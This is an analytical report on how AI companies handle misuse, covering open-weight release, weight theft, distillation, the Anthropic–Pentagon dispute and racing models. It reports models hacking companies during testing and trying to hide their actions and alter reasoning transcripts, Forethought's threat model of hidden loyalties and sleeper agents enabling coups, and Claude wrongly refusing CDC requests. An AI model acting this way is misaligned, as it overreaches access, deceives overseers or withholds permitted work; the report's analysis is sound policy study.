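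Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model released in July 2026, shows how little protection a released model can have. The UK's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it together. The Decoder reports that its safeguards did not block work on attacks, and that it was well behind the leading American models at offensive hacking but set a new high for open-weight models. TechInformed reports that it completed a simulated attack on a network. The NCSC had judged in an earlier forecast that capable open models were likely to lower the barrier for attackers.

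There is still a serious case for releasing weights. Open models are cheap and easy to adapt, and many respectable companies rely on them. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor used a Kimi model to help build its coding agent, and that the delivery company DoorDash gives Kimi some of its simpler work. A hospital or bank can run an open model on its own computers without sending confidential data to anyone, and nobody can cut off its access to a model it has downloaded. When the US government acted against Fable and Mythos in June, customers all over the world lost access to them the same day.

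Defenders can use open models too, including defenders in countries that American companies won't serve. Some people also don't trust the warnings about open models. The Batch's *Kimi K3 Redraws the Open Frontier, Muse Spark 1.1 Undercuts Competitors* is sceptical of some frontier labs' claim that open models are the danger and their own guarded models are the defence.

The danger of open release depends a lot on timing. If open models stay some months behind the best closed ones, defenders with early access to a model like Mythos can find and fix many flaws before attackers have a similar tool. This only helps if organisations install the fixes quickly, and many don't.

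A developer that wants to release a model's weights can also make the model less dangerous. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (The Next Web, October 2026) reported that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from its next model's training data to limit misuse. The model then scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%. Its predecessor had scored 33%. Moonshot published the weights on 4 November.

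Removing dangerous material from the training data is a sensible way to protect open models, because anyone who downloads a model can leave out a separate filter. *Deep Ignorance* (Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this method on biological weapons knowledge and found it much harder to undo with further training than other protections. Moonshot also gave up some useful ability by using this method, since the ability to attack software overlaps with the ability to secure it.

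But the removal only modestly reduced the score's rise over the predecessor's, from 57.5 points to 48. Moonshot kept about five-sixths of the increase in hacking skill and gave it to anyone with enough computing power to run the model. Hacking skill may be especially hard to remove this way, because much of it comes from being good at programming, which customers want. Moonshot seems to recognise the danger of criminal misuse, and it took a step it could have skipped, but it is difficult to call that danger a priority when the company released a model more than twice as good at hacking as its last one.

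### Stealing the weights

If a company keeps its model's weights private, anyone who stole them could run the model without any of the company's product safeguards. Running a frontier model takes a lot of specialised hardware, so the most likely thieves are governments and rival developers, although a criminal group could steal the weights to sell them.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the RAND research institute, is the usual yardstick for this danger. It identifies 38 ways to attack a company that holds weights and defines five security levels by the kind of attacker each should stop.

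| RAND level | Attackers it should stop | Typical resources of such an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, a few days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
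| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

To reach the higher levels, a company has to keep fewer copies of the weights, give fewer people access and isolate the computers that hold them. It can also limit how fast data leaves those computers, which Anthropic began doing in 2025. This works well because weights are very large files. If a model takes up a terabyte and the limit is one megabyte per second, a thief needs more than 11 days to get it out, which gives the company time to notice.

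The companies mostly claim publicly to have security around levels 2 and 3, and several don't use RAND's scale at all. In its 2025 framework, Google DeepMind recommends level 2 for models that could substantially help with cyberattacks or with weapons of mass destruction, and levels 3 and 4 for models that could accelerate or automate AI research. These are minimums for the whole industry, so Google's own security may well be better.

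Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, which is close to level 3, is meant to stop criminal groups, corporate spies and most insiders. It does not cover sophisticated insiders or states that target the company specifically. In its framework, Microsoft promises to protect models in its "High" category against most cybercrime groups and insiders. In theirs, xAI promises protection against a motivated attacker that is not a state, and OpenAI lists types of control, including regular outside audits, but does not specify which attackers they should stop. Meta's framework commits the company to protecting its most dangerous models from theft as far as is technically feasible and "commercially practicable".

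None of these companies claims it can keep out a leading state that is determined to get in. RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet achievable, so level 4 is a fairer test of the companies. Most of them say that hostile states are a major reason to worry about AI, but their published standards stop just below the level at which those states become the main threat.

Outsiders, including the panels that the Federation of American Scientists summarised, are even more pessimistic. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in November 2025 that Anthropic was probably not meeting its own standard. Its weights sit in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so they can be no more secure than those companies are. Anthropic has promised to withstand corporate spies, and Habryka thought this should include spies at the companies that host its models. Anthropic could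 reply that its hosts have some of the best security teams in the world and a lot to lose from such a theft, but no published audit settles the question.

Two incidents in October 2026 give a little direct evidence. In the first, the security startup Cathedral used AI agents to enter Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. Cathedral said the agents had reached salary records and internal messages, according to *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems* (eSecurity Planet, October 2026). Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. The intruders did not get model weights, source code or customers' conversations. Anthropic said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules for reporting flaws, while Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

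This incident suggests that Anthropic keeps its weights well apart from its office software, as RAND would recommend. But a startup got into a leading lab's internal systems in half a day, and a state could use salary records and private messages to find employees to bribe or blackmail.

The second incident involved an insider. On 9 October, police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in a conference room that executives use. TechSpot (October 2026) reported in *OpenAI employee arrested* that OpenAI had seen no sign of access to model weights. The engineer has pleaded not guilty. If the accusation is true, the target was executives' conversations, which can also be valuable because a rival that learns how a company trains its models may not need to steal one.

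Outsiders have also tried to reach unreleased models. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal who attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to access an unreleased version of Claude. Every attempt to reach that model failed, but the attacker stole some customers' access keys.

### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of a model's ability without obtaining its weights. In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many questions and trains a weaker model to imitate them. Companies routinely and legitimately distill their own models. It becomes a kind of theft when a competitor secretly uses false accounts to distill a model whose owner forbids it.

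Anthropic says that seven Chinese labs have done this to Claude since February 2026. Alibaba's campaign was the largest, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Moonshot accounted for over 23 million in the same period, and DeepSeek for over 12 million in two weeks of July. Anthropic competes with all three companies and bases these attributions on its own data, but it expresses high confidence in the attributions and gives considerable detail. It also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing some of their customers' requests to Claude and showing them Claude's answers. One of those customers was probably connected with the Chinese military. If so, a user Anthropic has tried hard to exclude was unknowingly using Claude.

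Distillation increases the danger of misuse because it copies a model's abilities without its safeguards. In Anthropic's experiments, a distilled model could gain dangerous biological and cyber abilities even when the copied answers contained little about those subjects, because general reasoning skill transfers. If the copier then releases the distilled model's weights, the original developer's protections are permanently lost.

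Distillation is also a direct threat to revenue, because it lets a rival offer similar abilities without paying for the research behind them. When Anthropic launched Fable, it built classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. The distillation classifier protects the company's business at least as much as the public. Anthropic has kept strengthening its defences against distillation, with systems that trace false accounts to the organisation behind them and identity checks for accounts that show signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country. The same checks catch some criminals and state hackers, who often buy access from the same resellers.

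Self-interest does improve security here, because a company that invests in stopping others from copying its models also becomes better protected against criminals. But a company that cares only about its trade secrets will stop investing when further security would cost more than the secrets are worth to it. Some measures, such as isolating the weights from most staff, also slow down research. The harm that a hostile state could do with a stolen model would fall mainly on other people, so the company has no commercial reason to pay for protection against it. This may be part of why the published standards stop around level 3.

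### When protection costs sales

Legitimate customers resist some of the most useful safeguards, and Anthropic's rule on storing data is the clearest case. Many businesses had agreements that Anthropic would keep none of their prompts or answers. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to its most capable models for 30 days, including traffic from these businesses. The rule mainly affected businesses because Anthropic already stored ordinary users' conversations.

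Anthropic had a good reason to store records of customers' exchanges with its models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that a sophisticated attacker may split an operation into many small tasks across several sessions and accounts. A system that checks each exchange and then deletes it can't connect those tasks. Stored records also help Anthropic notice when a criminal is using a customer's stolen access key.

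Banks, hospitals and law firms objected, since many of them work under strict rules about who may see their data. Less than three months later, Anthropic dropped the data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, writes that the company backed away after customers objected, and that OpenAI had already moved in the same direction. The Stack dates OpenAI's similar policy to August.

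Anthropic's new system is a fairly good compromise. Records of activity can stay in storage that the customer controls, while Anthropic's automated systems search them for signs of serious misuse. But the warnings go to the customer, and no one at Anthropic has to review them. This should work well if a thief has stolen a bank's access key or a rogue employee is misusing its account. It is much less useful if the customer itself is misusing the model. Anthropic also agreed to let eligible customers use Fable with no stored data until the system was ready. Days later, its threat report described how the platform for virologists had been reaching Claude through a service that stored no data.

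Competition probably made the rule harder to keep. A bank that disliked it could switch to OpenAI, which would gain the revenue and face the same monitoring problem. A company that requires a safeguard its rivals don't may lose customers without making the public any safer.

Restricted release should cost a company even more, since it turns customers away altogether. Anthropic sold no Mythos-level model to the general public between April and June, while it worked on the filters. This may have cost it less than it appears, because Anthropic may not have had enough computing capacity to serve all those customers. When Fable did go on sale, capacity was so short that Anthropic planned to remove the model from its standard subscriptions after two weeks.

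The June shutdown shows how a government can change these incentives. Before it, a gap in Fable's filters mostly endangered the people an attacker might target. After the government took Anthropic's two best models off the market over such a gap, every similar gap threatened the company's sales. Anthropic responded with a stricter filter and a public scheme for reporting jailbreaks, and it began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a shared way to rate the severity of jailbreaks. Ordinary fraud brings no comparable pressure. On the dating apps, conversations with the characters Claude played ran to about 2.4 million messages in two weeks, but the users who lost money to the studio were not Anthropic's customers.

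## Misuse by governments and by the companies' own leaders

Product safeguards do little to restrain a company's own leaders or its home government, and the companies' frameworks have no thresholds for misuse by either. The best evidence therefore comes from contracts, court records and the rules companies write for their models.

### How AI could help a small group seize power

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes the worst case in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). It argues that a very small group could use AI to take over a country, even an established democracy. It considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely plotters.

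Even dictators need soldiers to follow orders, civil servants to carry out policies, and workers to keep the economy running. If enough of them refuse, a seizure of power fails. AI that could do all these jobs would remove that check, because a ruler could have it built to obey one person. Forethought worries most about armies that replace soldiers with autonomous weapons and robots. A plotter might need to control only some of these machines, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could stop other forces from intervening.

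A developer could also give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it appears to serve the public while working for one person. In Forethought's example, a chief executive first replaces staff with AI systems that follow orders, then has them build a secret loyalty into the next generation of models. That generation passes the loyalty on to its successor, and eventually some of the models run military equipment. The executive never needs a human accomplice, who might report the plan. Researchers have already built simple demonstrations, called "sleeper agents", which hide their real goal until they have a chance to act on it.

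Finally, a few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves. Once AI can improve itself, one company might get far ahead of the others, and its leaders could restrict the best models to a small group, citing security. Forethought estimates that by 2030 AI companies could run one to ten billion copies of a human-level system. Each copy would work about five times as many hours as a person, so together they would do the work of 5 to 50 billion people. Forethought assumes that such a system would need no more computation than a human brain, which may be too optimistic. But even a thousandth of that workforce, working on hacking, weapons design and political strategy, would give whoever controlled it an enormous advantage.

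There are good reasons to doubt that this will happen soon. Forethought says that all three routes require AI far more capable than any that existed in 2025, and that the first two also require armies and governments to hand over important work to it. Armies will probably test such systems carefully, and if several companies have similar models, none has exclusive access. Forethought accepts that a single dominant project would be much more dangerous, and also thinks rivalry between countries could push armies to deploy AI before it is safe.

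The robot army looks the most distant, because replacing soldiers takes factories as well as software. The hidden loyalty is less far-fetched than it was in 2025. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's October prospectus, in which the company told investors that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. If fewer people take part in training a model, fewer are in a position to notice a leader tampering with it.

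A government could also abuse AI without staging a coup. Forethought notes that loyal AI systems in government would make it easier to watch people, spread propaganda and target political opponents. Surveillance is more urgent than a robot army because it requires much less advanced technology.

Forethought recommends that AI companies write rules against helping with coups into their models' instructions and their government contracts, and have auditors search models for hidden loyalties. It also recommends that companies maintain security that holds up even against senior executives, and share their best capabilities with several independent parties. It says governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier and ensure that no single person commands enough of it to stage a coup.

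Forethought admits that a leader intent on seizing power could undo many of these precautions. But it argues that some are hard for one person to remove, and that most leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. It also argues that leaders who do not know who will end up in power have good reason to want protection from each other. This argument from self-interest should appeal to someone who fears a rival's coup, but much less to someone who expects to be in charge of the leading AI project.

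### What Anthropic refused

The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, tested one of these recommendations. The fullest account is in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California wrote after reviewing both sides' evidence.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version called Claude Gov. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the military were already looser than those for ordinary customers. They allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

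These two limits were only contract terms. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's requests to Claude, and it could not alter a model or shut it off after delivering it. If the Pentagon had broken the contract by crossing the limits, Anthropic probably would not have known.

In autumn 2025 the two sides began discussing the use of Claude on a new military platform, GenAI.mil. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. It thought Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. For example, a US agency can buy people's location records from commercial data brokers without a warrant. A human analyst could study only a few people this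 way, but an AI system could build detailed profiles of millions.

Anthropic's first objection could disappear as models improve. Its second, to surveillance, is about people's rights, but the limit protected only Americans, so using Claude to watch another country's population would not have broken it.

On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every Pentagon contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude and called the company's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to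 make it provide Claude without restrictions.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February, after repeatedly offering to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply-chain label and barred every company that did business with the military from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Several agencies cut off access the same day. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

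### Two courts reach different answers

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March because Hegseth had used two laws, and a different court reviews each. Later that month, Judge Lin suspended the measures in the case before her. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed the finances of "a single private company" against having judges manage military technology during a war.

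| | District court, 27 August | Appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a procurement law from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can be a risk | An adversary who might sabotage or otherwise subvert a system | Any person who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever the motive |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish Anthropic for criticising the government | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
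| Result | Designation and wider bans struck down | Designation upheld |

Judge Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. She thought the government's talk of sabotage was a pretext. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo by Emil Michael, an under secretary, dated three days after Hegseth announced the decision. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April the government was also discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage.

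The government's explanation also changed. On 17 March Michael told the court that Anthropic might shut off or alter Claude during a military operation. A week later he dropped this claim and focused on the risk that Anthropic would tamper with a future version. Lin pointed out that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new version before using it. She allowed the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but not to punish Anthropic as a warning to others.

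The D.C. Circuit instead ruled against Anthropic, two to one, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic acted with "noble intentions", but held that the 2018 law concerns a supplier's actions, not its motives. In response to the point about delivered models, he noted that the Pentagon needs new ones, each of which Anthropic shapes through training. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the main arguments at length.

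Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the law was aimed at deceptive acts of subversion, while Anthropic had openly enforced limits in a contract. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) similarly criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's words pointed to different threats.

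On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the Secretary almost unlimited power over contractors who have shown no hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* reports that the company's supporters include Leon Panetta, a former CIA director. By 20 November the court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court probably will, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

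For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its supply chain, but Judge Lin's order blocks the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. The courts disagree about why the Pentagon acted, but they don't dispute that Anthropic refused two uses of its model after an explicit threat. This refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic gives some priority to preventing misuse by its own government.

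The refusal was also expensive. According to evidence that the government did not rebut in Judge Lin's court, reinstating all the measures would cut Anthropic's revenue from defence contractors and related clients by 50 to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions in lost business (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The government replied that the company's valuation had risen, and a principled refusal may well have helped it recruit staff and win customers. But Anthropic could not have counted on this in February, when it did not know whether any court would protect it.

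### Should elected officials decide?

The government argues that voters choose the people who run the armed forces but did not choose Amodei. Congress decides what the military may do, courts can enforce those limits, and voters can remove a president who breaks them. On this view, a company that adds its own limits puts its judgment above that of Congress, the courts and voters. In February, Amodei accepted part of this argument, saying that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions.

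The argument is also practical, because soldiers who rely on a model need to know that it will work. Thayer (2026) wrote *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the administration's position. Thayer argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates when it reserves control over lawful military uses. Katsas also took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model could fail during an important operation.

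The Pentagon cited some incidents to support this. In 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked promptly to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive also reportedly questioned Claude's role in the operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon the company had no objection.

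Michael said Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two limits. If that is accurate, it was a poor arrangement for a war, because a commander facing an incoming attack cannot wait for a company to answer the phone. That would be a good reason for the Pentagon to buy a different model, but a weaker reason to stop military contractors from using Claude for non-military work.

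The government's argument should also carry some weight with people who fear misuse by company leaders, because a chief executive who could decide which wars an army may fight with AI would hold a great deal of unelected power. But a company that declines to sell its AI for a particular use leaves the government free to buy from someone else or build its own system. If Forethought is right, this kind of refusal is worth keeping, because it limits the government's power in some of the ways that soldiers and civil servants do when they refuse an order.

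A lot depends on how well a "lawful" use requirement protects people. Forethought imagines an AI company that trains a system to follow any legal instruction, after managers reject stricter ethical limits as bad for productivity. The system then carries out unethical but legal instructions, including some that prepare for a coup. Laws can also be out of date, as Anthropic argued about surveillance.

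A clause that permits every lawful use also offers little protection against a government that acts first and defends itself in court later. In practice, the executive branch makes the first judgment about whether its own actions are lawful, and courts may take months to correct it. Federal agencies began carrying out Trump's order against Anthropic within hours, but Judge Lin took a month to suspend it and six months to rule that agencies had acted unlawfully. A secret surveillance programme could run for much longer, because the people being watched would not know they had anything to challenge.

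### What the other companies agreed to

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), it set out limits that sound much like Anthropic's: no mass domestic surveillance and no use of its models to direct autonomous weapons. It also banned high-stakes automated decisions, such as social credit scores.

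OpenAI's published contract language is weaker. It lets the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, and forbids the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy requires appropriate human judgment over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the Pentagon cannot loosen the limits by changing its policy. After public criticism, OpenAI added wording against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

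OpenAI also kept some technical control. It runs the models on cloud servers with its own safety systems, and some of its staff with security clearances can take part in the work. In principle this could protect people better than Anthropic's written limits, because OpenAI might notice a violation. In an internal memo of 27 February that later leaked, Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone. His opinion is not neutral, because OpenAI had just taken a contract that his company had lost, but OpenAI's contract does include the phrase that Anthropic refused to give the Pentagon.

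According to index.vn, Altman defended a different principle at a conference in March, saying it is "bad for society" if companies abandon their commitment to the democratic process. This is close to the government's argument. OpenAI's published red lines make it less persuasive coming from him, since a company that left the matter entirely to elected officials would not need any.

The other companies put up less resistance, at least in public:

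- Google dropped a pledge from its AI principles in February 2025 that had ruled out weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Its Gemini was the first model on GenAI.mil, the platform where Anthropic would not accept the Pentagon's terms.
- xAI accepted the "all lawful use" standard for classified work, as Axios reported in February 2026.
- Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors in November 2024. The weights of these models are public, so Meta has no practical way to enforce limits on a government that runs them on its own computers.

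Hegseth's January order covered every AI contract, so any company that signed a new one would have faced the same demand. In February he told Anthropic that it was the only supplier to raise these concerns. That claim was a negotiating position, and OpenAI evidently did raise some of the same concerns, but no other company is known to have lost its Pentagon business over them.

Some employees of OpenAI and Google disagreed with their employers and filed a brief supporting Anthropic in their personal capacities. Several technology trade associations also filed in support. The associations have an obvious reason to oppose a government power to blacklist suppliers, so their support doesn't show much concern about surveillance. The employees had less to gain and took some professional risk.

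This is clear evidence against the claim that the companies share a priority on misuse by powerful actors. Several companies say they oppose mass surveillance or uncontrolled weapons, but when the Pentagon asked for a contract without firm limits, only Anthropic is known to have given up the business. OpenAI may have obtained similar protections by negotiating, and a company that keeps working with the Pentagon may be able to do more good than one that has left. But neither point shows that OpenAI would have refused the contract if the Pentagon had rejected its limits.

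The dispute is even stronger evidence against the claim that self-interest makes AI companies careful. A company that refuses to help with surveillance loses a large customer and may face an official campaign against it. If the September ruling stands, Henderson's warning applies to every supplier. A company that cares only about its revenue should accept the Pentagon's terms.

Chinese developers face at least as much pressure from their home government. Neither Moonshot nor DeepSeek could expect to win a free-speech case against the Chinese military, so their lack of a public refusal is weak evidence of what their leaders believe.

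### Limits on leaders and staff

A company's leaders can use its best model without a contract. The main protections against misuse by them are security controls, records of what staff do, and the model's refusals.

Companies can write rules about whom a model should refuse. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a document it uses in training to explain how the model should behave. The constitution forbids Claude from helping any person or group, including Anthropic, to seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Its reasoning, which is close to Forethought's, is that past seizures of power needed many people's cooperation, so Claude should refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free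 press can still hold them to account, and whether they are acting openly.

OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the equivalent document for its models, rules out their use for persecution and mass surveillance. It also says OpenAI will not allow uses that undermine people's autonomy or participation in civic life. These rules are less specific than Anthropic's rule about seizures of power, and they address less directly what a model should do if the company's own leaders make such a request.

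These rules are useful, and a company that wanted to keep the option of seizing power would be unlikely to publish them. But they have two gaps. Anthropic's constitution covers only its general-access models, and a company can train specialised models differently for governments or internal research. The people who control training can also remove the rule from the next model. A trained refusal therefore protects well against misuse by a mid-level employee, but it does little to stop a chief executive unless other people would notice that the rule had been removed.

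Logs and audits are meant to detect such misuse, and Anthropic, for example, has promised to use AI to search its development records. The other American companies have promised to secure their model weights, which does more to stop an employee from stealing a model than to stop a leader who is entitled to use it from misusing it.

Researchers have warned that even ordinary protections are often missing inside the companies. At a briefing in Washington on 29 September, Alan Chan of GovAI said that models used internally have often had little safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". Gioino (2026) reported the warning in October in *'We can't trust them completely'* and noted that both leading companies had acknowledged such gaps. OpenAI said it had deliberately left safeguards off during the test in which its models broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic said its models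 were running without the monitoring and filters it uses on public versions when they hacked three companies during testing.

Chan was talking about models that got out of control, not about executives who misuse them. Companies also have a legitimate reason to remove safeguards in some tests, which is to find out what a model can do without them. But a model that can attack other companies without triggering an alarm could also do so on an employee's instructions. An insider would probably find this easier, because they know which systems are unmonitored and have a plausible reason to use them.

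The warning also casts some doubt on Anthropic's plan to search its logs with AI. Chan said the AI tools investigators used to review the records of the Hugging Face attack were "super, super unreliable". His colleague Sam Manning added that the models in that incident had tried to hide what they had done and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. A leader with the company's best models could try the same thing, so the records would need protection from the company's leaders as well.

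Outsiders can check very little of this. In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that AI could concentrate power and wealth within and between countries, which is more candid than most companies would be. But a warning to investors does not limit anyone's access to a model. Forethought's proposal to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties would do more, because a leader cannot quietly gain exclusive access to something that others already have. It would also cost a company more, since the lead over its rivals is a large part of what it sells. (The control that founders hold through their shares is a separate matter of ownership.)

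### The November dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 leaders at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta disagreed in public about who should hold power once AI is more capable than people. Axios reported on 25 November, in *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*, that some Anthropic employees think humanity will hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. It also cited past remarks by Amodei about handing life-critical decisions to AI. Altman and Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, both argued for keeping humans in charge, without naming Anthropic.

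Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wants people to surrender their free will (Newsweek, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, November 2026). He said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, and distinguished an AI that governs society from one that completes a task, such as driving a car. Anthropic added that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Axios stood by its report.

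The leaders' public positions are closer than the quarrel suggests, because all three want humans to stay in control, but they say much less about which humans. "Keeping humans in charge" could describe an elected government using AI under strong laws, or a president or chief executive commanding an army of obedient machines. In all the coups Forethought describes, a human is firmly in charge. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon is a flawed model for government contracts, but it did force the companies to take a position on which humans should have control.

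## When fear of disaster slows competing companies, and when it does not

The Pentagon dispute concerned misuse that does not threaten a company's survival. Self-interest is more likely to make a company careful about disasters that would ruin it along with everyone else. Even then, fear of rivals weighs against caution, because they may take a cautious company's customers and build the dangerous model anyway.

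Two company leaders described this problem at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he thought he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. Amodei agreed, but said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange and studies two companies that must each decide when to stop development.

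That September, after Amodei's call for a slowdown, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) published *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, which presents another model that tests the self-interest claim more directly. They ask when two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them.

### Two companies and one disaster

At every moment in this model, each company chooses how fast to develop, from zero (a pause) to one (full speed). Safety work advances at a fixed speed g between zero and one, so a company at full speed always moves faster than safety work. Racing means developing at full speed, and pacing means developing only as fast as safety work advances. There is no danger while the more capable company stays at or below the level safety work has reached. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time and permanently end both companies' profits.

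Four other quantities matter:

- α is how fast a company's profit grows with its own progress.
- β is how fast its profit shrinks with its rival's progress. It is smaller than α, so both companies gain when they advance together.
- r is the discount rate, which measures how much less a company values profit that it has to wait for.
- λ is the hazard rate, the chance of disaster per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. It applies only while capability is above the safe level. In the simplest version it is constant.

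The companies ignore everyone else's losses, so any restraint in the model comes from fear for their own profits.

Suppose both companies slow from full speed to g. Each loses (1−g)α in profit growth because it makes less progress, but regains (1−g)β because its rival also makes less progress. Each company's profit growth therefore falls by (1−g)(α−β), and in return it avoids the hazard λ. A company that slows down alone loses the full (1−g)α because its rival does not slow down.

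These two costs are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main result. The result describes equilibria, where neither company can gain by changing only its own plan.

- If λ is below (1−g)(α−β), racing is worth more than pacing even when both companies do it. Each can secure at least the value of racing whatever its rival does, so pacing from a tie cannot last.
- If λ is between (1−g)(α−β) and (1−g)α, slowing down is worth it together but not alone. Both racing and pacing are equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each company expects of the other.
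- If λ is above (1−g)α, a company that is ahead would slow down even against a rival that never will. Racing by both at all times is no longer an equilibrium, but pacing still is.

Only the leader can reduce the danger by slowing down, because the danger depends on the most capable model. A company that is behind adds no danger by catching up, so in the pacing equilibrium it races until it has caught up.

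### A worked example

If α = 2, β = 1, r = 3 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. The model has no fixed unit of time, but the numbers are easier to picture if one unit is ten years. The companies then discount the future at 30% a year. At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit by about 20% a year, and equal progress by its rival lowers it by about 10%. The cutoffs become hazards of 5% and 10% a year.

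The value of a steadily growing income is one divided by the difference between the discount rate and the growth rate. Pacing is therefore worth 1/(r − g(α−β)), which is 1/2.5, or 0.40. Since one unit of time is ten years, this equals four years of profit at today's rate. Racing doubles the growth rate, but the company adds the hazard to its discount rate because it might not survive to collect the profit, so racing is worth 1/(r − α + β + λ), which is 1/(2+λ).

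The table gives these values for three hazards. In the last two columns, one company starts a year ahead, exactly at the safe level, and slows down until its rival catches up two years later. The rival then either starts pacing too or keeps racing, in which case the leader starts racing again.

| Hazard while racing | Both pace | Both race | Leader slows, rival joins | Leader slows, rival keeps racing |
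|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 (3% a year) | 0.400 | 0.435 | 0.370 | 0.389 |
| 0.9 (9% a year) | 0.400 | 0.345 | 0.370 | 0.340 |
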